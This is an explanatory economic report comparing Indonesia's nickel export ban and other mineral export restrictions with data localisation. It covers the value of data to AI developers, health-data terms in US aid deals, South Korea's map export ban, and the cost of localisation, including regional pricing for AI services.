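To test this, Kee and Xie estimated the ratio for individual firms from customs records, then compared steel-using industries with other industries over time. Between 2011 and 2020, the ratio rose by 5.6% in the steel-using industries (Kee and Xie's slides date the same rise to 2022). These industries produce about a fifth of Indonesia's exports, so the effect on exports overall was about 1.1%, while the ratio for the whole economy was falling. The average steel-using firm became smaller relative to firms in other industries. New firms, which were smaller than established ones,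 made up a larger share.

The rise in domestic value is modest, and it may not all be due to the ban. The government imposed, relaxed and reimposed the ban in those years, so Kee and Xie did not fix a single start date, and the 5.6% may include the effects of anything else that helped steel users in the same period. Car bodies are also mostly carbon steel, which contains little nickel, so cheap nickel may have affected car makers less than the model implies. Kee and Xie did not measure productivity but inferred that it fell from smaller firms. Their interviews in Indonesia in April 2025 supported the general picture, though. More than a decade after the first ban, manufacturers still relied heavily on imported steel because Indonesian mills could make little of the quality they needed.

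Indonesia's larger ambition was to make batteries and electric cars. The ban on ore exports helped less with this because it only makes ore cheap. Ore with 1.7% nickel is more than 98% other material, so a smelter near the mine saves the cost of shipping that material. Refined nickel costs little to ship relative to its value, and Indonesia allows its export, so a battery maker in China or South Korea can buy it without moving to Indonesia.

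The figures fit this explanation. More than 90% of Indonesia's exports of ferronickel and similar alloys went to China in 2024, and most of its smelters serve the stainless steel industry. The government's category for the electric vehicle "ecosystem" received only 0.1% of downstreaming investment that year. In 2025 a group led by the South Korean company LG withdrew from a planned $7.7 billion battery project after five years of negotiations. LG cited market conditions and slowing demand for electric vehicles, while the government said the talks had taken too long. *Indonesia's global electric vehicle ambitions require better green industrial policy* (2025), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, finds a serious gap between Indonesia's aims for electric cars and its policies for reaching them.

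Some battery investment has since arrived. Indonesia began exporting nickel sulphate, a battery ingredient, in 2023. It sold $527.5 million worth in 2024, at about twice the price per kilogram of ferronickel. The Chinese company Huayou took over the project that LG had abandoned. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries, broke ground in mid-2025 on a nearly $6 billion project that runs from nickel mining to battery recycling, according to Seasia's *The EV supply chain is taking shape across Southeast Asia* (2026). Its battery plant in Karawang, near Jakarta, is due to start with a capacity of 6.9 gigawatt-hours a year. CATL expects the whole project to create 8,000 direct jobs, less than a tenth of the number at Morowali.

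Car makers need skilled workers and predictable rules more than they need nearby ore. Fanggidae and Harahap (2026) argue in *Why EV makers choose Vietnam, not nickel-rich Indonesia* that Indonesia's volatile regulations and shortage of high-tech skills are sending manufacturers to Viet Nam, which has no comparable nickel industry. Battery technology is also shifting towards lithium iron phosphate, which contains no nickel, as the Canadian think tank IISD notes in *Developing Sustainable Nickel-Based Battery Value Chains in Indonesia and the Philippines* (2026).

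Indonesia has responded by demanding more processing. In November 2025 it introduced new restrictions on smelters that make only intermediate products. Under Prabowo Subianto, who became president in 2024, the state is tightening its control over nearly every part of the industry, according to Fulcrum's *Prabowo's Nickel State*. Negara (2026) argues in *Indonesia's nickel rule changes are spooking Chinese investors*, citing a leaked letter of grievances, that such changes could drive away capital that Indonesia still needs. Demanding a bigger share of the smelters' profits would correct the weakness in the last row of the table, but a government that used tax holidays to attract investors cannot easily change the terms without making future investors more cautious.

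### Coal and the WTO

Nickel smelting uses a great deal of energy, much of it from coal-fired power stations next to the plants. SOAS estimates greenhouse gas emissions from nickel smelting at 170.2 million tons by 2023. Bosker and colleagues found that the smelters also increased mining employment in coal districts elsewhere in Indonesia. Their university's summary reports severe air pollution around the smelters and warns that the damage may outweigh the gains in jobs. In the example, pollution is a further cost on top of the 45, and the smelter does not pay it. If smoke does 10 worth of harm to the smelter's neighbours for each unit of ore, the country loses 25 from the ban instead of 15.

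Mines have also caused deforestation, polluted water and displaced communities. After protests over mining in Raja Ampat, an area in Papua with three-quarters of all known coral species, the government revoked the licences of four of the five companies there. In June 2025 the national planning ministry launched a plan to cut the nickel industry's carbon emissions by 81% by 2045.

The European Union challenged Indonesia's ore ban at the World Trade Organization in November 2019. A WTO panel ruled in November 2022 that the ban broke trade rules, and Indonesia appealed the following month. The appeal has stalled because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body. SOAS points out that the delay allowed Indonesia to keep the ban and secure the investment. A country that imposed a ban now could therefore expect to lose a WTO case but still have years to build smelters.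 It might face other pressure, however, as Indonesia did when it made promises about mineral exports in its 2026 trade agreement with the United States.

### Bauxite, cobalt and rare earths

Bauxite is an especially useful comparison because the same government banned its export on the same day. Before 2014 Indonesia was the world's largest exporter of both ores, and China was the main buyer. Bauxite output fell by 96% in the first year. Chinese companies then bought ore of similar quality from Guinea at a similar price, so the ban gave them no reason to build refineries in Indonesia. Few other investors would pay the high cost of building them.

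The export value of products containing bauxite fell by 33%, and each affected district lost around 1.5% of its jobs, mostly in mining. Workers found few openings in other industries. By 2023 only two districts had working bauxite refineries. Nine more plants were under construction when Indonesia imposed another full ban on bauxite exports in June 2023, so the industry may still grow, but the mining districts will have waited about ten years for it.

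Indonesia had less than 5% of the world's bauxite reserves, but about 44% of the world's nickel reserves in the latest estimate. Its share of exports before the ban was therefore a poor guide to its bargaining power, which depended on how quickly buyers could open mines elsewhere. Nickel buyers also had some alternatives, and China bought more from the Philippines after 2014, but Indonesia's ore was cheaper and easier to process.

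The government exempted copper from the strict ban and charged an export duty instead, which it later dropped. Even so, SOAS reports that demanding processing rules created uncertainty and led to economic losses.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest producer of cobalt, has used its market share to raise the price. In February 2025 it banned cobalt exports, and in October it replaced the ban with annual quotas of 96,600 tonnes until the end of 2027. Cobalt prices rose by roughly 160%. At that price a seller earns as much as before even if it sells 61% less. Such a policy can raise a country's income without new factories, whereas other bans are meant to bring in smelters. The risk is that higher prices give battery makers another reason to choose designs without cobalt.

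The Congo's earlier limits on unprocessed cobalt seem to have had results closer to Indonesia's. Utamawati and Yusuf report that both countries exported less raw material, attracted investment and processed more at home, mostly in the stage just after mining and mainly through Chinese companies. The OECD working paper *Trade and domestic effects of export restrictions* found a similar pattern in case studies of cobalt, lithium and nickel in the Congo, Zimbabwe, Argentina and Indonesia. The gains in domestic value were generally concentrated in the first steps of processing or went largely to foreign investors, and they depended on general investment conditions. Even so, around 70% of world exports of cobalt and manganese faced at least one export restriction in 2022–24, according to the OECD.

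Export restrictions can also help industry in other countries. China limited exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, in the 2010s, when it dominated their supply. Kee and Xie describe work by Alfaro and colleagues, who found that the limits spurred innovation among Japanese companies that used the metals. Utamawati and Yusuf add that export industries using rare earths grew outside China. China's dominance gave it power over its customers, but over time they came to need less of what it sold.

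### When bans have worked

Researchers who have studied these cases largely agree on what a ban needs in order to work. Bosker and colleagues stress investment in processing, enough energy and infrastructure, and buyers who cannot easily switch. SOAS adds strong world demand and a supply chain that suits local processing. The evidence on ownership and on changes of policy suggests two more conditions. Put together, a ban is more likely to build an industry that benefits the country when:

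1. Buyers cannot replace the material within a few years, either with supplies from elsewhere or with a different technology. This is the main reason why nickel and bauxite turned out differently.
2. Local processing can come close to foreign costs. Indonesia had rich ore and cheap coal, and Chinese companies brought methods that suited the ore. If the cost gap stays at 15, the country goes on losing for as long as the ban lasts, however many smelters it has.
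3. Investors believe that the ban will last, and the government can afford to wait for them. Indonesia's five years of warning brought almost no smelters because investors expected it to back down. In 2017 it partly did, under pressure from lost revenue.
4. The country receives a good share of the profits, through taxes, local ownership or competition among smelters that raises the price of ore and labour. Indonesia did badly on this, which is why its export figures say little about how much richer the ban made it.
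5. Demand for the product holds up as new plants open. Indonesia's ban coincided with a boom in stainless steel and electric cars, but the market now has too much nickel.

Indonesia's experience since 2022 shows how the first and fifth conditions can conflict. A country with most of the world's ore could raise the price of the metal by selling less of it, but Indonesia's ban attracted so many smelters that supply grew. If new smelters in the worked example pushed the metal price down from 130 to 110, the country would earn 65 on each unit, compared with 100 before the ban. *Indonesia's nickel curbs struggle to convince markets* (Home, 2026) argues that Indonesia is finding it much harder to use its dominant position to control prices than it was to build that position. Some Indonesian refiners have already cut output and laid off workers.

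SOAS advises governments to consider export taxes, quotas and subsidies before they ban exports. In the worked example, a tax of 15 on each unit of exported ore would leave miners with 85 from a foreign buyer, which a local smelter could just match. Each unit still exported would earn the treasury 15. If no smelter came, the mines would stay open, and the government would learn that local processing costs more than it had assumed.

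## Does keeping data at home work as keeping ore at home does?

For most data it does not, because a country that sends a dataset abroad still has it. Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports removed the foreign buyers, so miners had to accept a lower price from smelters at home. Indonesian smelters could not use ore that had gone to Chinese steel mills. But a firm in Boston and a firm in Nairobi can train models on the same hospital scans on the same day.

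### Why data do not run out

Economists call a good non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without using it up. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of the economy around this property. In the model, a firm produces goods with workers and data. Each sale gives the firm more data, as each mile that customers drive gives a car company more to learn from. The data that a firm can use, D, come from two places:

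D = αxJ + (1 − α)B

J is the data from the firm's own customers, x is the share of those data that it uses, and B is a bundle of data that all the other firms have shared. α sets how much the firm's own data matter compared with the bundle. The firm's output is D^η × L, where L is the number of its workers and η measures the importance of data. Every firm uses all of B at the same time, which would be impossible with a pile of ore.

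Jones and Tonetti set η at 0.06, so doubling a firm's data raises its output by only about 4%. But if a thousand similar firms pooled all their data, each would have about a thousand times as much and could produce about 50% more with the same workers.

In the 2019 working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti compare several rules for who controls data, counting both consumption and privacy. When firms own the data, people are as well off as if they had 93% of their consumption under the best arrangement. When the government bans firms from selling data to each other, the figure is 40%.

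Jones and Tonetti offer the 40% as an illustration, not as an estimate of the damage from localisation. The ban in their model stops all data sales, including those between neighbouring firms. A localisation law lets home firms share with each other, so the damage depends on how many of them there are. In the model, an economy gets the extra growth from pooling data if each firm sells to a quarter of all the others, but not if each sells to only ten. Sharing within a small country is closer to the case of ten firms.

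*Is data nonrivalrous*, a reply from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, argues that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The definition also matters for localisation, because firms often want data for the advantage it gives them over competitors, and that advantage disappears when everyone has the same data. Contracts can also make data scarce. If a hospital sells a foreign company exclusive rights to its scans, domestic start-ups lose access to them, just as domestic smelters lose access to exported ore. Banning exports would prevent this, but so would banning exclusive licences, which would still let the hospital earn fees from abroad.

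### What it is worth to shut others out

Suppose a health agency holds a dataset worth 10 to users at home, and three foreign companies would each pay 10 to license it. Without a ban, the country gains 40: 10 from home use and 30 in fees. With a ban, it gains only the 10 from home use. Unlike the ban on ore, which made ore cheaper for smelters at home, a ban on data does not lower the price for home users, because they were never bidding against foreigners for a limited supply.

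The ban therefore benefits the country only if exclusivity raises the data's value to home users by more than 30, from 10 to over 40. This could happen if foreign companies' products got worse without the data and home companies won customers from them. But if those customers are also at home and end up with a more expensive or worse product, the companies gain partly at the customers' expense, and the country gains less than the companies do.

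Without foreign fees, the agency may not produce the dataset at all. Suppose that digitising and labelling the records costs 25. With the fees, the country gains 15 after paying that cost, but the 10 from home users does not cover it. Similarly, a mine may shut when the price of ore falls. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) finds that firms already tend to invest too little in data and share too little of it, partly because others can reuse data and property rights are vague.

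Supporters of localisation usually have a different situation in mind, in which foreign companies now take the data without paying. The country earns 10 with or without a ban, so it loses no fees by imposing one, and the ban is valuable because the country can use it to bargain for payment. If the companies agree to pay 12 to regain access to the data, the country earns 22.

| Case | Worth to home users | Foreign fees | Country earns |
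|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, foreign companies pay | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ban, exclusivity adds nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban, exclusivity adds 35 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| No ban, the data leave unpaid | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ban, then foreign companies agree to pay 12 | 10 | 12 | 22 |

"Unpaid" can be an overstatement, though, because people get services such as Gmail partly in exchange for their data, as Jones and Tonetti point out in *Consumers should own their data*. If an app's owner responded to the ban by withdrawing a free service worth 5 to home users, the country would need more than 5 in fees to be better off.

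A foreign company will not pay more for data than they are worth to it, or more than it would cost to replace them. If data are worth 30 to a developer that can replace them for 8, the country cannot get more than 8. The government also has to bargain without a market price. Nickel has a daily price on a metals exchange, but the World Bank finds that data have no standard public marketplace, so buyers and sellers mostly negotiate each deal separately.

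### Which data foreign developers can replace

Indonesia's bauxite ban failed mainly because China could buy similar ore from Guinea. Foreign AI developers can often do without a country's data just as easily, because each extra piece of data improves a model less than the one before. Jones and Tonetti fitted a curve to studies in which Google and Facebook researchers trained image-recognition systems on increasing numbers of images. On average, doubling the number of images cut the error rate by about 6%.

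Suppose one country holds a tenth of all the useful images of some kind, and a model trained on all the images is wrong 10% of the time. On the fitted curve, a foreign developer who loses that country's images has an error rate of about 10.1%. A home developer with only that country's images has an error rate of about 12.1%. The ban barely affects the foreign developer, but the home developer would be much worse off if other countries copied it. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates for speech recognition, translation and image classification, some of which give a much steeper curve. On the steepest, the error rate would be about 10.4% for the foreign developer and 22% for the home developer.

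The calculation assumes that one country's images are as useful as another's. This is reasonable for photographs of cats, but less so for data about a particular place or people. Jones and Tonetti describe research by Bajari and colleagues, who found that Amazon's sales forecasts improved as the company gathered more weeks of data on a product, but hardly improved when it added data on more products of the same type. Similarly, a model that predicts malaria cases in Zambia probably needs Zambian records, and more records from Brazil would not help much.

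**Public text and video** are the easiest to replace. According to the World Bank, English pages make up 45% of the world's web addresses, although only 19% of people speak English. A developer who loses one country's English pages will not notice. Videos are more evenly spread across languages, and about 21% of those on YouTube are in English and 7.6% in Hindi. A developer who cannot get Hindi call-centre recordings from India can look for Hindi speech on YouTube, if the law and the platform allow it.

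Developers can also generate synthetic data, meaning artificial text or images that imitate real ones. Amazon has used synthetic text to improve its models in languages with little real text. The World Bank notes that repeatedly training a model on generated material can make it worse, although keeping real data in the mix may prevent this. Synthetic data are harder to use in health care and education, where making realistic examples takes specialist knowledge. Researchers have still made progress there, for example by using physics models to generate lung images of Covid-19 patients.

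Recordings of a small language are hard to replace, but that gives its country little bargaining power. A developer who cannot get recordings of a language with 300,000 speakers can leave it out, and may lose very little money. The speakers lose out, because speech tools on their phones and in their clinics will not work in their language. A language's data are worth withholding only if they are hard to replace and enough people abroad want them.

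Health records are scarcer and more valuable. For a common condition such as skin cancer, a developer can train on scans from many countries, though it may need local scans to check that the model works on local patients. For diseases or drug resistance found mainly in one region, that region may be the only source of data. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reports that governments around the world now treat their citizens' health records as national assets.

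### Copies that have already left

A foreign smelter needs new ore every week, so an export ban affects it as soon as its stocks run out. A developer who already has a copy of a dataset can keep using it after the ban. Many countries are in this position, because platforms based mostly in the United States already hold much of what people there have posted on social media.

Genetic sequences show how hard it is to charge for data that others already have. Scientists have long put them in open databases, where drug and seed companies can download them. Governments set up the Cali Fund under the UN's biodiversity convention so that companies using the sequences could contribute to conservation. By the end of 2025 it had received $1,000 in contributions, according to the Cali Fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). Contributions are voluntary, which partly explains the low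 total, but a country could not force payment by withholding sequences already in the databases.

Leaks are also worse for data than for ore, because a single leaked copy can end a country's exclusive control of a dataset, while smuggling out a shipload of nickel ore leaves the rest of the mine intact. According to ProPublica, health data on some 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a medical research project, appeared for sale on the Chinese website Alibaba.

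Defenders of localisation can reply that many data lose value with age. Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Chiou and Tucker, who found little evidence that search engines become much more accurate when they keep their logs for longer. If old searches add little, a search company needs a steady supply of new ones, and a country that cuts off the supply could regain some bargaining power within a few years. This argument works well for data on searches, road traffic and disease outbreaks, but less well for voice recordings or photographs of skin lesions, which can train a model just as well ten years later.

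### What a country needs besides the data

Indonesia's smelters opened because Chinese companies brought the money and the methods, and because raw ore is expensive to ship. Data costs almost nothing to send, so only the law keeps its processing in the country it came from. Unless the law also covers models, a foreign developer required to train on the data in that country could rent chips there for a few weeks and then take the finished model abroad, leaving the country with only the rent.

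A country needs chips, data centres, well-prepared data and top researchers to build its own advanced models. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), this is out of reach for most developing countries in the near term. Adapting an existing open-weight model takes far less, and a hospital or start-up with useful local records may be able to do it. But it could do this without a ban on sending data abroad, since it can still use its records when a foreign company has a copy.

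The records also have to be usable. An ore body lies in one place, but developing countries' data are often scattered, as the World Bank found. Rizk and Schonwetter (2024), in *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology*, use the term "data lock" for data that political or technical barriers keep inside national statistical offices. An export ban doesn't give local researchers access to these data or make local companies share theirs. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical example, firms that own their data sell only 13% to others, because they fear that competitors will use the data to replace them. If 40 hospitals each kept their own scans, a ban would leave the country with 40 small datasets.

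### Two cases of refusal

Defenders of localisation say governments can get a better deal by refusing to hand over data, and some governments have. The clearest recent examples come from negotiations over American health aid to Africa, although these governments were refusing proposed terms, not applying localisation laws. After closing its main aid agency, the United States began asking for access to health data as a condition of new funding. It says it needs the data to audit programmes and track outbreaks, and that it receives only aggregated data that do not identify anyone.

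Uganda accepted and gave the United States direct access to nine health data systems for seven years, in return for up to $1.7 billion over five years. Kenya also agreed to seven years of access for five years of funding. American negotiators were therefore asking for data that did not exist yet, which supports the argument that a continuing supply is worth more than old copies.

Zambia held out for better terms in its health deal with the US. *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals*, in Health Policy Watch, reports that a leaked draft offered $1.012 billion over five years, down from an earlier $1.5 billion, and required ten years of data sharing and 25 years of information on dangerous pathogens. The two governments signed a deal on 8 October 2026 after removing the clauses on patient data and specimens, according to *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*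 (Zimba, 2026). The US contribution was $1.52 billion, about 50% more than in the draft, and Zambia kept its data.

Zambia may owe this more to its copper than to its data. It is Africa's second-largest copper producer, and Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*, points out that it got better terms than its neighbours while it still had a minerals deal to settle with Washington. Zambia's health minister, Roma Chilengi, denies that the health deal was linked to minerals. In any case, the United States dropped its request for the data without offering to pay for them, so the outcome does not show that Zambia could have sold them.

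Other countries refused and lost funding. Zimbabwe turned down a $367 million agreement that a government spokesperson called "asymmetrical", according to Semafor. allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026) reports that Zimbabwe and Ghana will miss out on the funding. ProPublica describes the loss of aid as already devastating. Some countries negotiated shorter terms for sharing data, with extra protections.

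Kenya's courts have had to weigh the same choice. allAfrica's *Court of Appeal Clears Kenya-U.S. Health Deal for Implementation Pending Appeal* (2026) reports that in October the Court of Appeal temporarily let the agreement go ahead because stopping it could interrupt treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. On 8 December the High Court struck it down, finding that the process leading to the deal had breached the constitution, according to Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026). One of the petitioners, a consumer federation, had argued that once the data were abroad, Kenyan courts and regulators would have no power to recall them or oversee their use.

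The second case is closer to an ore ban. South Korea's government has detailed maps of the whole country at a scale of 1:5,000, on which a centimetre stands for 50 metres. The Investor reports that Google asked to take them abroad in 2007 and 2016, and that the government refused both times, citing national security. Only domestic companies could use the maps. Google Maps worked poorly in South Korea, and two local companies, Naver and Kakao, came to dominate the market.

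The refusal led to a deal, but it took 19 years. On 27 February 2026, under pressure from the United States, the government approved the export with conditions. According to The Korea Times, Google must process the raw maps on a Korean partner's servers, blur military sites and export only limited navigation layers. South Korea can halt the exports if Google breaks the conditions.

The ban met most of the conditions that made ore bans work. Foreign companies had no ready substitute for the maps, and an old copy would not have been useful for long because roads and buildings change. South Korea also had companies that could turn the maps into a good product. These companies were locally owned, unlike most of Indonesia's nickel smelters, so more of the profit stayed in the country.

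It is harder to say whether South Korea gained overall from the ban. The Korea Times' *Google wins Korea map access after 20-year freeze* reports that some experts expect domestic losses of up to 197 trillion won ($132 billion) over ten years now that the ban has ended, while others expect competition to make Korean companies innovate faster. That figure is the top of a forecast and leaves out what Korean users will gain from better foreign services. The government's mapping agency estimated in 2021 that exporting the maps would generate about 4.1 trillion won of output through tourism, according to BizHankook. The two figures measure different things, so one cannot be subtracted from the other, but they do show that the ban helped map companies partly at the expense of hotels, restaurants and visitors.

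### Which data resemble ore

Keeping data at home works most like keeping ore at home when only one country can collect the data, it has never released them, and they go out of date quickly. The data must also be in demand abroad, or local companies must be ready to use them.

| Data | Can foreign developers do without them? | What a ban could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text and ordinary images | Yes, and they already have copies | Almost nothing |
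| Records from users of foreign apps | Old records often, new ones less easily | A chance to bargain, if the app's owner earns enough in the country to stay |
| Speech in a small language | No, but they may drop the language | Very little, and its speakers lose |
| National health records | For common conditions, mostly; for local diseases, often not | Fees or better terms, if the country has combined the records |
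| Detailed, regularly updated maps | No, if the state controls the surveys | A lead for local companies, where they exist |

The effect of keeping data at home also depends on a country's size. Jones and Tonetti observe that small countries such as Luxembourg are not poorer for having few inventors, because ideas eventually spread everywhere. Data may not spread this way, since their owners can encrypt them and control who sees them. A country as large as China could therefore gain a lasting advantage from its own population's data, especially if its government pushed companies to share. Luxembourg would be much worse off if every country kept its data at home, because its companies would lose access to nearly all the data they can now use.

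## What does data localisation cost?

A rule that only requires firms to keep a copy of some records in the country costs most of them little. A rule that also bans the data from leaving costs more, especially for small firms and for countries too small to attract a cloud company's data centre. Firms' own reports, published prices and economic models all support these findings. Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost to a whole economy, because the economy-wide estimates are simulations, and the largest estimates come from scenarios in which every country restricts all of its data at once.

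### Where the 15–55% figure comes from

The World Bank's *Moving toward an outcome-based approach for digital sovereignty* repeats an OECD estimate that strict localisation rules raise the cost of hosting data by 15–55%, "especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). The range comes from Del Giovane and colleagues, who took it from an online questionnaire that the OECD and the WTO ran in May and June 2022. Of the 85 firms that completed it, across 32 economies, 25 were in Japan and about three-quarters were large.

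The questionnaire asked firms to estimate how much a rule would add to their total data management costs, which include equipment and lawyers. It did not ask what they paid for hosting. On average, they expected a rule requiring a local copy to add 16%, and one requiring local storage and banning transfers abroad to add about 55%. Around three in ten said they did not know.

The 55% depends heavily on the OECD's decision to count firms that would stop operating in some markets as if their costs had risen by 500%. Eight per cent of the respondents, or about seven firms, said that a ban would make them stop, and they contribute 40 of the 55 percentage points (8% of 500%). The other respondents contribute about 15. The 500% is a guess at how much a firm loses by leaving a market.

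Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 a month, including $5,000 on data management. Using the OECD's estimates, a local-copy rule would raise its data management costs by 16%, adding $800 a month (1.6% of total costs), and a ban on transfers would raise them by 55%, adding $2,750 (5.5%). Without the 500% assumption, the ban would add about $750. However, the firms were asked how much more a ban would cost than a local copy, so the 55% may come on top of the 16%, for a total increase of $3,550. These estimates reflect what a few dozen mostly large firms expected in 2022, so they are a poor guide to what a start-up in Nairobi would pay today.

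A server's location affects what it costs to run. Bauer, Ferracane and colleagues (2016), in *Unleashing Internal Data Flows in the EU*, found that running a data centre in the most expensive EU country cost twice as much as in the cheapest. They wrote for ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade. A firm required by law to keep its data in the most expensive country could therefore pay up to double to run a data centre. But they also found that customers bought two-thirds of computing services, such as hosting and consulting, from suppliers in their own country, and only 18% from the rest of the EU. Some of those customers were obeying localisation rules, but many others probably preferred a nearby supplier, and a localisation rule costs them nothing until they want to move.

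### What AI companies charge for a chosen region

The evidence is better for AI, because the sellers publish their prices. They charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and several now charge a premium, nearly always 10%, for requests that must run in a chosen region rather than anywhere.

Google Cloud charges $3.00 per million input tokens for its Gemini 4 Neon model if the request can be processed anywhere and $3.30 if it cannot. The output price rises from $15.00 to $16.50. OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on models released since 5 March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, the company charges 1.1 times the standard rate for all its recent models when a request must stay in the United States. On Anthropic's rate card, that raises the price of Claude Mythos 5.1 from $10 to $11 per million input tokens and from $50 to $55 for output.

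An American customer who insists on American servers pays the same 10% extra as a customer elsewhere who insists on a region, although the United States has more data centres than any other country. The charge therefore more likely compensates the seller for being unable to send each request to whichever chips are idle than for expensive local electricity or buildings. Customers who choose a region may also get a less reliable service, since Google Cloud says its global service has better availability and fewer errors from exhausted capacity. But it warns customers with rules on where processing happens not to use the global service, because they cannot control or know where a request goes.

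If the start-up in the example spends $2,000 of its $5,000 on requests to an AI model, regional processing adds $200 a month. This is a modest price for complying with a law, and the best-documented cost of localisation for AI. These are list prices, which large customers can often negotiate down.

Customers can pay the extra 10% only where a seller offers a region. Anthropic's own service has two settings, the United States and the whole world, and stores data only in the United States. Customers who need another location have to buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and Australia as places where customers can keep their data, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists up to 27 single regions,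 but only two larger zones, the EU and the United States, within which Microsoft can spread requests. Li, a Google engineer, announced a similar pooled service for Claude, also only for the United States and the EU. A bank in Ghana that had to process its data there could not legally buy any of these services at 110% of the normal price. It would have to run an open-weight model on its own machines or do without.

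New models can also reach a region late. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*, in late 2025 OpenAI let business customers store their data in several regions but offered to keep inference within the region only in the United States. A European company could use the service if its rules covered only storage, but not if they covered processing. Google Cloud's August 2026 price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, gives both global and regional prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash but only a global price for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a test version. AWS's *Regional availability by models* also lists different models for different regions of Amazon's cloud. Customers under strict rules therefore have fewer models to choose from, and sometimes older ones.

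Users in countries that restrict data flows may also get less from AI products made abroad. According to OECD/WTO, Sun and Trefler found that adopting AI raised a digital service's number of foreign users tenfold, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions. This finding covers data-flow restrictions in general, including conditions on transfers, not just localisation.

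### Small firms and small countries

Some costs of complying with a data rule, such as disk space, grow with the amount of data. Others are much the same for a firm of any size, including legal advice, a second set of security controls and staff to look after them. Respondents to the OECD and WTO questionnaire attributed about half the cost of complying with rules on cross-border transfers to each category.

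Suppose the same is true of storage rules. Then $400 of the start-up's extra $800 a month is fixed, and the other $400, or 8% of its data costs, grows with its data. A competitor with a hundred times the data spends $500,000 a month, so it pays an extra $40,000 in variable costs and the same $400 in fixed costs. The rule adds 8.1% to its bill, compared with 16% for the start-up. A larger firm's fixed costs would really be somewhat higher, but the gap would still be wide.

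Del Giovane and colleagues interviewed 11 companies in early 2023, most of them headquartered in G7 countries. Payment companies said that server space was cheap, but that each extra copy of the data needed the same protection as the original, which meant more equipment and staff. They said they would pay for this in large markets, and perhaps pass the cost on to customers, but might withdraw from small markets or stop investing in them. Cloud companies said that under the strictest rules they would serve only countries where they already had data centres or could build one at a profit.

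That threshold depends on how many customers a country has. If the smallest worthwhile data centre cost $10 million a year to run, each customer's share would be $200 in a country with 50,000 business customers and $10,000 in one with 1,000. The same law could be a nuisance in India and drive every foreign provider out of a small island state. Local companies might then take over the market, as some supporters of localisation want, but the interviewees expected them to offer worse and more expensive services. The interviewees had an interest in saying so, because those companies would be their competitors.

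Airlines gave an unusual example of how even the mildest rule, a duty to keep a copy of data in each country, can be costly. Bookings change by the second, and every airline, travel agent and airport has to see the same version, so in practice an airline keeps one master record in one place. Under the rule, it would have to keep all the copies identical in real time. The same duty costs little for company accounts, which change slowly.

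### Evidence from firms' behaviour

The most detailed study of what firms did, rather than what they said in questionnaires they expected, concerns the GDPR, which is not a localisation rule. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses a global cloud provider's monthly records for tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. It compares firms operating only in the EU with similar American firms in the same industry, before and after the law took effect in 2018. This method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

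Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing power. Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms combine data and computing power, and found that firms could not easily replace one with the other. They then calculated that data must have become 22% more expensive on average to explain the fall in storage. The increase was 28% for software firms and 15% for manufacturers, and it was smaller for larger firms.

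The effect on the firms' total costs was far smaller. Data made up only 23% of what firms spent on data and computing together, so the cost of producing information rose by 3.9%. Because information is a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing, which added up to €18.1 billion a year for the EU firms in those industries.

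This is the strongest study of its kind, partly because it uses monthly usage data metered by the provider. One of its four authors works for Microsoft, and the funding they acknowledge came from American public agencies. But it covers every duty the GDPR imposed, including keeping records of processing and appointing data protection officers, and does not separate out the limits on transfers. It also leaves out multinational firms, which have the most data to move, and any effect on innovation. For localisation, the study is mainly useful for estimating how higher data costs would affect a firm's total costs. Even if a rule made data a fifth more expensive, an ordinary firm's total costs would rise by well under 1%, though the increase would be much larger for a firm that sells AI services.

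*Firm productivity.* Ito and Tomiura (2025), in *The Productivity Effects of Cross-border Data Flows*, studied the opposite change, when firms start collecting data abroad. They surveyed Japanese firms with at least 50 employees in 2019 and 2021, found 300 that had started collecting data overseas between the two surveys, and compared them with 1,500 that collected data only in Japan or not at all. Value added per worker rose about 4–5% more in the firms that had started. Total factor productivity, a measure of how much a firm produces from given amounts of labour and capital, rose 5–6% more. Most of the gain came in 2022, the second year.

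Such a firm might lose some of this gain if a foreign localisation law stopped it from bringing its data home. Ito and Tomiura suggest as much, but they did not study any law. The firms that started collecting data abroad were already more productive than the rest, and such firms are often expanding there in other ways too. The comparison adjusts for exports, foreign subsidiaries and research spending, but the test of whether the two groups had been diverging before 2021 was borderline for total factor productivity (p = 0.099). Public research money funded the work, and a Japanese government-backed institute published it.

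Ferracane, Kren and van der Marel (2019) found in *Do Data Policy Restrictions Impact the Productivity Performance of Firms and Industries?* that stricter data policies were associated with lower productivity in industries that depend on data, particularly in countries with strong technology networks. They scored countries' data policies from 0 (open) to 1 (virtually closed) for each year from 2006 to 2017, weighted each score by how much an industry relies on data, and compared the result with the productivity of firms in developed economies. They based the weights on American figures so that a country's own rules could not affect them.

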